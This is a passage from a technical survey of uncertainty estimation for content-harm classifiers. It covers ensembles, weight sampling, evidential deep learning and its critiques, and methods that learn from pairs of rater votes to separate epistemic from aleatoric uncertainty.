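The ensemble did best overall among the methods trained on majority labels. Dropout was slightly ahead on hate speech, but by less than the variation between models, and neither method was much use there. About 46% of the hate speech test posts counted as ambiguous, so calling every post unambiguous would have given an error rate of 46%, compared with the ensemble's 43%. The methods also differed in which texts they ranked as most uncertain. Only 18 film snippets were in the top 100 for all three of dropout, label smoothing and the ensemble.

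The hate speech result is partly due to the limits of the data. With about three raters per post, the votes are nearly always either unanimous or split two to one. A post that 90% of people would judge the same way still splits three random raters 27% of the time, while a post that divides people evenly gets a unanimous verdict 25% of the time. No method could correlate strongly with such a noisy target. But the single model trained on soft labels, which are vote shares from the same small panels, reached a correlation of 0.375 against that target, five times the ensemble's figure. For estimating disagreement, keeping the votes therefore helped far more than training four extra models.

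### Weight sampling on GoEmotions

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, combined soft labels with weight sampling and split the entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts. They used the full GoEmotions dataset, in which three to five raters chose among 28 categories for each of about 54,000 Reddit comments. The labels describe emotions such as gratitude and annoyance, not judgments of harm, so the results can only suggest what might happen with toxicity.

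They froze RoBERTa and trained only a final linear layer, with 21,532 weights out of roughly 125 million. Their sampler ran for eight cycles of 2,500 steps, added noise during the last quarter of each cycle, and saved five sets of weights per cycle. Discarding the first two cycles left 30 sets. They compared these with a single layer, 20 dropout passes and an ensemble of five layers, training each once with soft labels and once with majority labels.

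For each emotion with enough comments, they averaged the aleatoric estimates and compared the average with how often raters disagreed about that emotion. The first two columns below show the rank correlation between the two across 23 emotions on the validation data. The last two show the AUROC for detecting test comments on which the soft-label model's top emotion differed from the majority label.

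| Method | Correlation, soft labels | Correlation, majority labels | Errors, total entropy | Errors, epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.209 | 0.273 | 0.683 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.250 | 0.308 | 0.679 | 0.537 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.290 | 0.359 | 0.679 | 0.526 |
| Weight sampling | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.639 |

Weight sampling came first in every column. On the test data, its correlations fell to 0.336 with soft labels and 0.417 with majority labels, but it still led the other methods. These correlations are imprecise because there are only 23 emotions; the 95% interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.10 to 0.78. They also describe whole categories, so a method could score well by learning which emotions people often disagree about, without being able to tell which individual comments divide people. Alies and colleagues' correlations are lower partly because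 they measured disagreement about individual texts, which is harder to predict.

Oddly, every method had a higher correlation with majority labels than with soft ones, so the soft labels cannot be the source of this advantage. They also did not clearly help the predictions match the raters' votes. Inoshita and Ueno measured this match with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Weight sampling scored 0.490 with soft labels and 0.492 with majority labels. The soft-label ensemble did worse, at 0.528, but temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by a single fitted number, lowered its divergence to 0.470 and raised weight sampling's to 0.528.

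The comparison also reversed on the 28.5% of validation comments where the first three raters had disagreed and the dataset's creators had added more raters. These comments matter most for studying disagreement. With majority labels, weight sampling matched the votes on them less well than the ensemble did, because it gave almost no probability to the emotions that a minority of raters had chosen.

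In error detection, the aleatoric part alone had an AUROC of 0.698, the same as total entropy, so adding the epistemic part gained nothing. For the ensemble, the epistemic part was barely better than guessing, probably because of the experiment's design. Training a linear layer on fixed features is a convex problem, so five runs with different starting points all move toward the same minimum. This removes the usual source of an ensemble's diversity. A deep ensemble in the original sense, in which each member trains all its layers separately, might have done better.

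Inoshita and Ueno also used the epistemic part for active learning, in which a model selects examples for people to label next. Over 20 rounds of 500 comments, random selection gave final accuracies of 0.456, 0.453 and 0.454 in three runs. Selecting by total entropy was slightly better, at 0.461, 0.457 and 0.457, while selecting by the epistemic part gave 0.297, 0.084 and 0.201. They attribute the collapse to rare emotions. The training data have 14,219 neutral comments but only 77 that express grief, and the selection concentrated on such rare categories until the labelled set no longer resembled the data. Harm datasets are also imbalanced, so a platform that sends the comments with the highest epistemic scores for labelling could have the same problem. Selecting varied batches might prevent it, but Inoshita and Ueno did not test this.

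Because only the last layer varied, 30 sampled predictions took only 1.13 times as long as one. Training took about four minutes, slightly less than for the single layer. But the size of the estimates depended heavily on the settings. Average total entropy was 1.31 nats with four cycles, 1.16 with eight and 1.04 with twelve, so a moderator could not learn what a given value means across settings.

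### Why epistemic estimates shrink as models grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks can have lower estimated epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect it to be higher because they can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks and networks with dropout on two sets of small images, varying network size and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, the epistemic estimate fell as the networks grew. On photographs of animals and vehicles, it was low for large networks with little training data, where it should have been highest. In one experiment with fewer than about a thousand photographs, adding images even raised the estimate.

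Fellaji and Pennerath used the epistemic estimate to separate familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that the estimate was usually higher for the familiar images. The larger networks were also more accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Ensembles of large networks may disagree less because each network already acts as an ensemble, averaging over many internal parts before it gives an answer. Kirsch proposed this explanation in 2024, and *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it. Suppose that small networks' scores for a comment have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that a large network in effect averages 16 independent small ones. The standard deviation between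 large networks is then 0.2/√16 = 0.05, so the epistemic part of the variance drops from 0.04 to 0.0025. This drop occurs without any new information about the comment, because the disagreement is now inside each network, where an ensemble doesn't measure it.

Some of the decline is legitimate, because larger models also know more. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured both effects in models that predict the next token. They split a model's avoidable error into a part that averaging with other models removes, which shows up as disagreement, and a part that all the models share. With ten times as many parameters, disagreement fell by about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, while the shared part fell by about 32% to 53%, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable error. On this evidence, a low epistemic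 estimate from a very large model is somewhat more informative than the same estimate from a small one, at least for ensembles whose members were trained separately from the start.

### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

Christensen and colleagues found that the arithmetic of the entropy split is another reason for low epistemic estimates. With a finite number of predictions N, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot occur, whatever the models output.

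If five models each give a probability of either 0 or 1, the aleatoric part is zero. Total uncertainty is also zero if all five agree, but if one gives 1 and the rest give 0, the average is 0.2 and the total is 0.500 nats. Purely epistemic uncertainty of 0.2 nats, for example, is therefore impossible. To get a total between 0 and 0.5, the model that differs must give a probability between 0 and 1, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. That model's entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and averaging over the five models divides it by five, so the region of impossible values ends at an aleatoric value of ln(2)/5 = 0.139 nats. For N models the limit is ln(2)/N, which is 0.069 nats for ten models and 0.023 for thirty. Christensen and colleagues proved where the region's boundary lies for two classes, and conjecture the same for more.

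The effect on harm classifiers is larger than these numbers indicate, because most comments get low scores. Suppose that five models give a comment an average score of 0.05. They disagree most if four give 0 and one gives 0.25. Total uncertainty is then 0.199 nats, of which 0.112 is aleatoric and 0.086 epistemic. The epistemic part can't exceed 43% of the total, even if the models have learned nothing relevant to the comment. In the variance split, it can't exceed 21%. With five models, most of the entropy counts as aleatoric whenever the average score is below about 0.07. With twenty models, all of it could count as epistemic at an average score of 0.05, if one model gave 1 and the others 0.

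Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, held back three classes, and used the uncertainty estimates to detect images from those classes. Larger ensembles detected them better, and a larger share of their uncertainty was epistemic. Part of that increase is a statistical artefact, because a small sample of models understates the spread of the population it comes from, so they also applied a correction for it. Larger networks had a lower epistemic share, down to about 20%, and the aleatoric part often detected the unfamiliar images better than the epistemic part did. Christensen and colleagues attribute the drop in epistemic share partly to confident predictions clustering in the region where the arithmetic forces the aleatoric part to be larger.

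### When every model misses the insult

None of these corrections would help with comment A if the models agreed on its score because they shared a flawed representation of it. In the toy classifier, the coded insult had its own weight, which the training data did not constrain, but a classifier built on a pretrained model has no such weight. Its final layer receives the base model's representation of the comment as a list of numbers. If the base model represents the insult as the innocent phrase it resembles, comment A looks like thousands of harmless comments in the training data. The Laplace curvature is then high, the weight samples coincide, and five separately trained final layers all give a score near 0.05.

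Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement between models falls as they share more of their training. They started small language models on a shared training run, then continued each one separately with the data in a different order. Models that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models. By extrapolation, the reduction would be 82% for models that separated with a tenth of the training left. When only adapters varied after a late separation, disagreement was another two to four times lower. A fine-tuned harm classifier is an extreme case of late separation, but its last stage teaches a new task, so these percentages may not carry over exactly.

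*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it reports that adapter ensembles were more diverse than explicit ensembles of whole networks. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that those whole networks also started from a shared pretrained model. Both results can hold, because adapters may vary as much as models fine-tuned from one base in other ways, and still much less than models pretrained separately. Rewarding models for disagreeing does not help either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, disagreement rose mainly because the individual models got worse.

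Combining models from different developers is more promising, because the training data of one may have included the slang, but their errors are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and did so more often when both were accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly.

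Their formula shows why the gain from using more diverse models is small. If two models each miss a fraction m of coded insults, and their errors have correlation ρ, the fraction they both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). For m = 0.2, that is 4% with independent errors, 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% with 0.36. The more diverse pair, with a correlation of 0.26, still misses about twice as many insults together as an independent pair would, and the two models do not disagree on those comments. Lowering m by adding labelled examples of the slang would help more than adding models, but a platform has to know about the slang before it can collect examples.

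## Evidential classifiers

An evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution from a single network in a single pass, so running it takes about a fifth as much compute as running an ensemble of five. Training is difficult because labels record only what raters chose, not how much epistemic uncertainty the network should assign to a text. The loss function has to supply that information.

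### Evidence as a count of votes

The best-known version comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. For each of K classes, the network outputs a number e_k that can't be negative, which they call the evidence for that class. Everything else follows from these numbers:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

mean prediction for class k = α_k / S

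vacuity = K / S

The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. With two classes it is a Beta distribution, whose density at a probability θ is proportional to θ^(α₁−1) (1−θ)^(α₂−1). Evidence works like a count of votes. If someone considers every share of toxic votes equally plausible and then sees 40 votes for "toxic" and 40 for "not toxic", Bayes' rule gives the Beta distribution with parameters 41 and 41. Nobody has voted on a new comment, so the network has to estimate how many votes its training is equivalent to.

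For comment A, the coded insult, the classifier should output no evidence. Both parameters are then 1, so the distribution is flat, S is 2, the mean is 0.5 and vacuity is 2/2 = 1. If the classifier outputs 40 units of evidence for each class for comment B, the sarcastic jab, the mean is again 0.5, but S is 82, vacuity is 2/82 = 0.024, and 95% of the distribution lies between about 0.39 and 0.61.

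Unlike the epistemic part of the entropy split, vacuity is greatest under complete ignorance, which is one of Wimmer and colleagues' requirements. But vacuity has no aleatoric counterpart, so researchers who want both measures usually apply the entropy split to the Dirichlet distribution. For B, this gives 0.687 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.006 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

The Dirichlet form also restricts what the network can express. When both parameters are at least 1, a Beta distribution can't have peaks at both ends, so it can't represent the belief that either everyone or no one would flag a comment. *Not Just How Much, But Where* argues more generally that the distributions implied by deep networks rarely have a Dirichlet shape.

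### Training losses

Sensoy and colleagues compared three losses and preferred squared error. If y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and p_k is the mean prediction, the loss for one example is

Σ [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)]

The first term measures the error. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. A penalty discourages the network from producing evidence it can't justify. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a flat distribution, calculated after resetting the labelled class to α = 1, so it applies only to evidence for the wrong classes. Its weight, λ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. In the paper's tests, a network trained this way on handwritten digits was much less confident about pictures of letters than dropout or an ensemble was, and about as accurate on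 digits.

The penalty assumes that each example has one right class, which is a problem for comment B. Suppose the training data contain an unlimited number of similar jabs, each with a single label, and half of the labels are "toxic". By symmetry the best output has the same parameter, a, for both classes. The average loss is then

0.5 + 0.5/(2a + 1) + λ(ln a − 1 + 1/a)

With λ = 1, this is lowest when a is about 1.12, so vacuity is 0.89. With λ = 0.01, it is lowest when a is about 25, so vacuity is 0.04. *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, uses a final weight of 1 for one set of images and 0.01 for another. If every label were "toxic", the penalty would never apply to evidence for that class, and vacuity would fall towards zero at either weight. At a weight of 1, high vacuity can therefore mean that people disagree about the label, however many examples the network has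 seen.

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) proposed prior networks, which are trained to match a target Dirichlet distribution for each input. For an ordinary training example, the target is sharp and near the labelled class, such as parameters of 81 and 1 for a toxic comment. For an out-of-distribution input, the target is flat. Training therefore requires out-of-distribution examples, usually borrowed from another dataset. This is a serious limitation for a harm classifier, because a network that has learned to give flat outputs for recipes may still be confident about a coded insult in an otherwise normal comment.

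The direction of the divergence also matters. The original loss measures the divergence from the target to the network's output. For B, half of the targets are (81, 1) and half are (1, 81), and the single Beta distribution that fits them best has both parameters near 0.22. It peaks at 0 and 1, so B looks like a comment that either everyone or no one would flag. Malinin and Gales reversed the divergence in 2019, which changes the best fit to (41, 41), the correct result.

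*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) trains without out-of-distribution data. It uses normalizing flows, which are networks that output a probability density, to estimate how densely the training examples of each class surround a new input in the classifier's internal representation. The evidence for "toxic" is the number of toxic training examples multiplied by the density of the new text among them, so a text far from all the training data gets almost no evidence. The loss is the expected cross-entropy minus λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. The entropy term rewards wide distributions.

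| Method | What the loss rewards | Out-of-distribution examples | Density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues | Low squared error, little evidence for wrong classes | No | No |
| Prior networks | Closeness to sharp or flat targets | Yes | No |
| Posterior networks | Low cross-entropy, wide distributions | No | Yes |

### What a label can teach

Proper scoring rules such as cross-entropy reward a forecaster for reporting the true probability. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that none of the evidential losses similarly reward an accurate report of ignorance, because the labels depend on a true probability but nothing in the data depends on a true second-order distribution.

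The simplest evidential loss averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. If half of all raters would flag a comment, and the reported distribution has mean 0.5 and variance v, the expected squared error for the next vote is 0.25 + v, which is lowest when v = 0. This holds whether the training data contain ten votes or ten million, so minimizing the loss always produces complete certainty.

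Penalizing concentrated distributions prevents this, but the weight of the penalty then determines how concentrated the distribution is. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the distribution with the lowest loss, on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a flat distribution. With a weight of 0.00001, the entropy was already 0 after ten tosses. With a weight of 0.1, it was 6.53 after 100 tosses. Raising the weight a hundredfold, to 10, raised the number of tosses needed to reach the same entropy a hundredfold, to 10,000.

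The entropy fell as the tosses accumulated. These numbers correspond to a single penalty for the whole sample, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, where the data eventually outweigh the prior. Evidential training instead adds a penalty for every example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the data. Bengs and colleagues note that the penalty's weight could be reduced as the dataset grows, but the designer would then be setting the uncertainty by hand.

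Their second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), examines whether some other loss could work. Their theorem covers only two classes of loss, but the central difficulty applies to any loss. Suppose one forecaster believes that either everyone or no one will flag a comment, with equal probability, and another is sure that exactly half of raters will. Both expect the next vote to be "toxic" with probability 0.5, so they expect the same score for any given report under any loss that depends on the report and that vote. No loss can therefore make the truth the uniquely best report for both of them. A loss that scores only the mean neither penalizes nor rewards a truthful report.

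Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which affects the result. Their argument concerns losses that compare a prediction with one label at a time. Two votes on the same comment would distinguish a forecaster that predicts the raters will agree from one that predicts they will disagree half the time.

### Comparison with retrained models

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) tests evidential scores by comparing them with the spread in predictions among ordinary classifiers trained on different samples of the same size. If the predictions for an input change a lot from one sample to the next, the data don't determine them well.

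This requires many fresh training sets, so they used simulated data. Each example had one feature, x, between 0 and 0.5, and a positive label with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they drew 100 sets of each size, trained an ordinary network on each set, and compared the spread of these networks' predictions with the Beta distributions from evidential networks of the same architecture. They also looked at x from 0.5 to 1, where there were no training data.

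When the loss was averaged over the Beta distribution without a penalty, the distribution collapsed almost to a point, as the theory predicts. In longer runs, its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the spread among the retrained models, especially where there were no data. None of the weights tried, from 0 to 0.5, removed this mismatch.

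Other evidential losses score only the mean prediction, and they failed differently. Forty runs on the same 1,000 examples produced very different parameters, because distributions with the same mean, such as Beta(1, 1) and Beta(41, 41), have the same loss. An ordinary classifier has a similar ambiguity. It exponentiates one raw output per class and divides by the sum, so adding a constant to every output changes the sum but not the probabilities. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats the ordinary classifier as a special case of a simplified evidential one.

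Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training set. λ determines the budget's size, and the network can divide it among examples. Scores may therefore be useful for ranking inputs even though their absolute values mean little. Jürgens and colleagues partly acknowledge their benchmark's limits. It depends on the chosen architecture and training procedure, and they don't regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty. Like any ensemble, it could also miss comment A if no training set contained the insult.

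### Scores that stay flat as data grow

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what models learn from many of these losses. They also found an error in the 2022 proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which set the entropy of a single point to 0 when the correct value for a continuous distribution is minus infinity. But their own analysis is at least as critical of the methods.

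For reversed prior networks, posterior networks and several relatives, they show that the ideal output for an input from the training distribution is

α_k = 1 + (true probability of class k)/λ

The formula does not include the number of training examples. For comment B, a weight λ of 1/80 gives parameters of 41 and 41, the output that looked reasonable earlier, and a vacuity of 0.024. A weight of 1 gives parameters of 1.5 and 1.5 and a vacuity of 0.67. S is 2 + 1/λ for all familiar texts, so vacuity does not distinguish among them. The weight also changes the aleatoric estimate for B, from 0.687 nats at 1/80 to 0.553 at 1, although the raters are the same.

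Shen and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs of ten kinds of object. As they trained on more images, accuracy rose, but the average epistemic estimate on test images hardly changed. An ensemble's estimate can also be badly scaled, but this failure is more basic, because an epistemic estimate is supposed to detect a shortage of data.

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential classifiers are good at spotting unfamiliar images because they work like an older kind of detector, which trains a network to give a high total output for familiar inputs and a low one for unfamiliar inputs. In their tests, detection always improved as the weight λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. With two classes, λ = 0.0001 sets the ideal vacuity of every familiar input at 0.0002, as if each prediction rested on 10,000 votes. The outputs at the best setting for detection are therefore hard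 to interpret as amounts of evidence.

The formula also doesn't tell us what happens to comment A, because it only describes inputs that the training distribution covers. Nothing forces S to be small elsewhere unless the loss includes out-of-distribution examples or a density estimate. Neither addition gave a clear advantage on the image tests. Methods that used out-of-distribution examples were sensitive to the network's architecture, and density estimates could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions. Language models typically represent a text with hundreds of numbers, so density estimates may be difficult for text too.

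### Repairs and replies

Shen and colleagues propose a fix, Bootstrap-Distill, which trains an ensemble of models on different subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic estimate did fall as the data grew, and it was the best or nearly the best method at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying errors. The ensemble's extra computation happens during training instead of each time the classifier runs, which may suit a platform that scores millions of comments. But the single network also learns any mistake that all the models in the ensemble share.

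*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) keeps the evidential form but corrects how evidence depends on the data. It proves that vacuity under the standard loss stays the same even when the network has the true label probabilities. In its method, one model predicts those probabilities and another estimates density, or how common similar inputs are. The evidence for a class is the number of training examples, times the density at the new input, times the predicted probability. If comment B has the equivalent of 80 nearby examples, the parameters are 41 and 41. With twice as much data, they become 81 and 81, and vacuity falls from 0.024 to 0.012.

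This is much closer to what a moderator would want to know. However, a density is an amount per unit of volume, so stretching or shrinking the representation changes the apparent number of neighbors. The method also depends on the representation separating comment A from harmless uses of the same words. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) similarly bases evidence on distance, but measures it from learned prototypes of each class.

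Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend evidential classifiers by reinterpreting vacuity. A full Bayesian treatment has uncertainty about the label, about the label probabilities for a given input, and about the network's weights. Evidential classifiers fix the weights, so Liu and colleagues treat vacuity as uncertainty about the label probabilities, which they call distributional uncertainty, and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights. They accept that vacuity does not vanish with unlimited data. This makes the theory more coherent, but the method leaves out uncertainty about the weights, which a moderator would need to judge whether there was too little training data.

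The framework lets a designer choose the prediction for a comment without evidence. Adding 1 to each class gives such a comment a mean prediction of 0.5. In Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic, a designer could instead add 0.16 for "toxic" and 1.84 for "not toxic". The total is still 2, so vacuity is still 1 when there is no evidence, but the prediction is now 0.08. An unfamiliar comment would then have a low toxicity score, with high vacuity showing that no evidence supports that score.

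Some researchers accept the criticism and keep using the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, treats evidential learning as a heuristic and relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep its distributions from collapsing. Using the method this way can be reasonable if the scores are used only to rank items and someone has checked the ranking on similar data.

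### The missing tests on harm

None of the studies above ran that check on harm classifiers. Sensoy and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested images, while Bengs and colleagues and Jürgens and colleagues used simulated data. HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that several raters marked as hateful, offensive or normal, is the obvious choice for a test. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used it to compare training on majority labels, training on soft labels, and a network with a separate output for each annotator, but did not include an evidential classifier. None of the three methods recovered accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, though calibration improved.

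Posts like these would be a hard test for vacuity. Many are contested but not unusual, so a good epistemic score should be low for them and high for unfamiliar slang. The image benchmarks mostly test whether a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so a classifier could pass them and still confuse unfamiliar posts with contested ones. A test on harm data would need both contested and unfamiliar posts, training sets of several sizes, and more than one penalty weight.

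## Learning from several labels per item

Evidential losses fail partly because each training text has only one label. Labels from two raters on the same text provide information about epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty that single labels do not.

### Why one label per text cannot identify the split

Suppose a classifier cannot tell 100 comments apart and gives them all a score of 0.5. If raters would split evenly over every comment, the score is right for each one and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. But if every rater would flag the same 50 comments and none would flag the other 50, the score is wrong for every comment and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

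With one vote per comment, both groups produce about 50 "toxic" labels and 50 "not toxic" labels. Collecting more comments would not help, because a new comment from either group has a 50% chance of getting a "toxic" label. With two independent raters per comment, the expected results are very different:

| Votes on the same comment | Contested group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Both "toxic" | 25 | 50 |
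| One of each | 50 | 0 |
| Both "not toxic" | 25 | 50 |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about doctors who judge from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast.

The argument depends on the classifier being unable to separate the comments. If it could learn a word that appears only in the harmful half of the mixed group, single labels would be enough to correct its scores. Ensembles and Bayesian methods rely on the model being able to learn the true pattern. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), simulated data had a pattern too fine for the models to fit, and an ensemble converged on a wrong answer with little estimated uncertainty.

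Storing the two votes as a soft label does not solve the problem. The cross-entropy for a soft label of 0.5 equals the average of the cross-entropies for one "toxic" vote and one "not toxic" vote. If the classifier treats all 100 comments alike, its loss therefore depends on the total number of votes of each kind, not on which votes belong to the same comment, so it learns a score of 0.5 for both groups. A method has to use the votes on each comment jointly to separate the groups.

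### From disagreement to a split

Let p be the share of the rater pool that would flag a comment. Two independent raters disagree about the comment with probability 2p(1 − p), since either one could be the one who flags it. The average of this probability over a group of comments is the rate at which pairs of raters disagree, so we can measure it without knowing p for any comment. This average is twice the aleatoric part of the variance split.

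The total is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. It is the rate at which two votes would disagree if they came from different comments, picked at random from the group. The law of total variance connects the two rates:

2m(1 − m) = average of 2p(1 − p) + 2 × variance of p

If m is 0.5 and 30 of 100 pairs disagree, the total of 0.50 splits into 0.30 aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic. The variance of p is then 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.32, which is the typical distance between the score of 0.5 and a comment's true share. With only 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 0.21 to 0.39, so the epistemic part could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.29. Quadrupling the number of pairs would halve the width of this range.

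If seven of ten raters flag a comment, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of raters disagree, a rate of 0.467. Wulczyn and colleagues' dataset of personal attacks has at least ten votes per comment, so it would allow this calculation. They reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, which uses a similar calculation. For yes-or-no labels, alpha is 1 − (disagreement rate within comments ÷ disagreement rate across the whole dataset). If a classifier gave every comment the same score, about 45% of its uncertainty on those labels would therefore be epistemic, and the other 55% would be aleatoric, which improving the classifier could not remove.

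The collision probability is the probability that two independent labels agree. In the earlier paper *Collision Probability Matching Loss for Disentangling Epistemic Uncertainty from Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Narimatsu, Ozawa and Kumano (2023) used it to estimate the squared error between the predicted and true distributions, and they treated this error as epistemic uncertainty.

### Predicting both votes

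Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict pairs of votes. For yes-or-no labels, it outputs a probability for each of the four combinations and is trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Both the score and the disagreement rate are calculated from these four probabilities, whereas other models learn to predict disagreement directly. Once trained, the network needs no votes on new comments.

The four numbers also give the probability that a second rater flags the comment if the first one did. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies from a neighbor. Someone who already knows how raters divide over a comment learns nothing about the second vote from seeing the first, while someone who doesn't know can improve the prediction. They measure the improvement as

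V = P(toxic) × [P(second toxic, given first toxic) − P(toxic)]

V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the contested group and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the mixed group. In the group with 30% disagreement, both raters flag 35 of the 100 comments, so the conditional probability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 and V is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.10, the same variance of p as before.

Ordinary calibration requires that, among comments with a score of 0.5, the average share of raters who would flag them is 0.5. Johnson and colleagues define second-order calibration by also requiring the reported variance to equal the actual variance of p among comments that the model treats alike. They prove that a model meets both conditions if its predictions about pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense, and that each second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one such pair predictor. Familiar ways of improving calibration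 can therefore also improve the epistemic estimate. Training on pairs encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it.

If the model is calibrated, at least 95% of comments with a given V have a true share within √(V/0.05) of their score. That distance is 0.1 when V is 0.0005, but 1.41 when V is 0.10, which is too wide to rule out any share. For yes-or-no labels, Johnson and colleagues also show how to adjust these intervals for a miscalibrated model using a separate set of labelled pairs, without assuming anything about the true distribution.

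They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network on a related dataset with three labels per image, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested it on the other half. For a harder test, they added classes and scrambled the center of each image. The variance each method estimates should equal the actual squared error of its probabilities, and the table compares the two.

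| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder test | Actual, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Distance-aware network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Distance-aware network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder test, but its reported variance stayed the same. Training on pairs gave almost exactly the right variance on both tests. This advantage came from using the two labels jointly, since the other methods trained on the same labels as separate examples. Training on pairs also did not reduce accuracy. The distance-aware network scored 94.9% on the easier test with or without pairs.

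Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so Johnson and colleagues also compared reported and actual values within narrow groups of images. On the easier test, the average gap was 0.009 for the distance-aware network trained on pairs, 0.018 for an ordinary network trained on pairs, 0.039 for the ensemble, and 0.377 for the evidential classifier.

### Higher-order calibration

The variance of p does not fully describe a group of comments. Suppose two groups both have a mean of 0.5 and 30% disagreement. In the first, 82% of raters would flag each comment in one half of the group, and 18% would flag each comment in the other half. In the second, 60% of comments would split raters evenly, and the rest would be divided equally between clearly harmful and clearly harmless. Two votes per comment cannot distinguish the groups, although their average entropies are 0.477 and 0.416 nats. With four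 votes per comment, the panels would be unanimous on 44.5% of comments in the first group and 47.5% in the second, a difference that would take thousands of comments to detect reliably.

Ahdritz and colleagues extended the pair method to any number of votes. Their predictor outputs a distribution over possible values of p. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all texts that receive the same output, the true values of p follow that distribution. The correct output puts all its weight on 0.5 for the contested group, and splits it equally between 0 and 1 for the mixed group.

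Their main theorem shows what the entropy split measures when a predictor is higher-order calibrated. The aleatoric estimate for a text equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of all texts with the same output, and the epistemic estimate equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of those texts' true label distributions from their mean. The proof is short because identical distributions have the same average entropy. The theorem makes no assumptions about how people label texts, and it also applies to ensembles and Bayesian methods whose predictions happen to be calibrated in this way.

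Nobody observes p directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues use panels of k independent votes and predict the distribution of vote shares in such panels. For two classes, even a perfect prediction of this distribution can differ from the distribution of true shares by up to 1/(2√k), where the difference is the average distance the predicted shares would have to move to match the true ones. This limit is 0.25 for four votes, 0.10 for 25 votes and 0.05 for 100.

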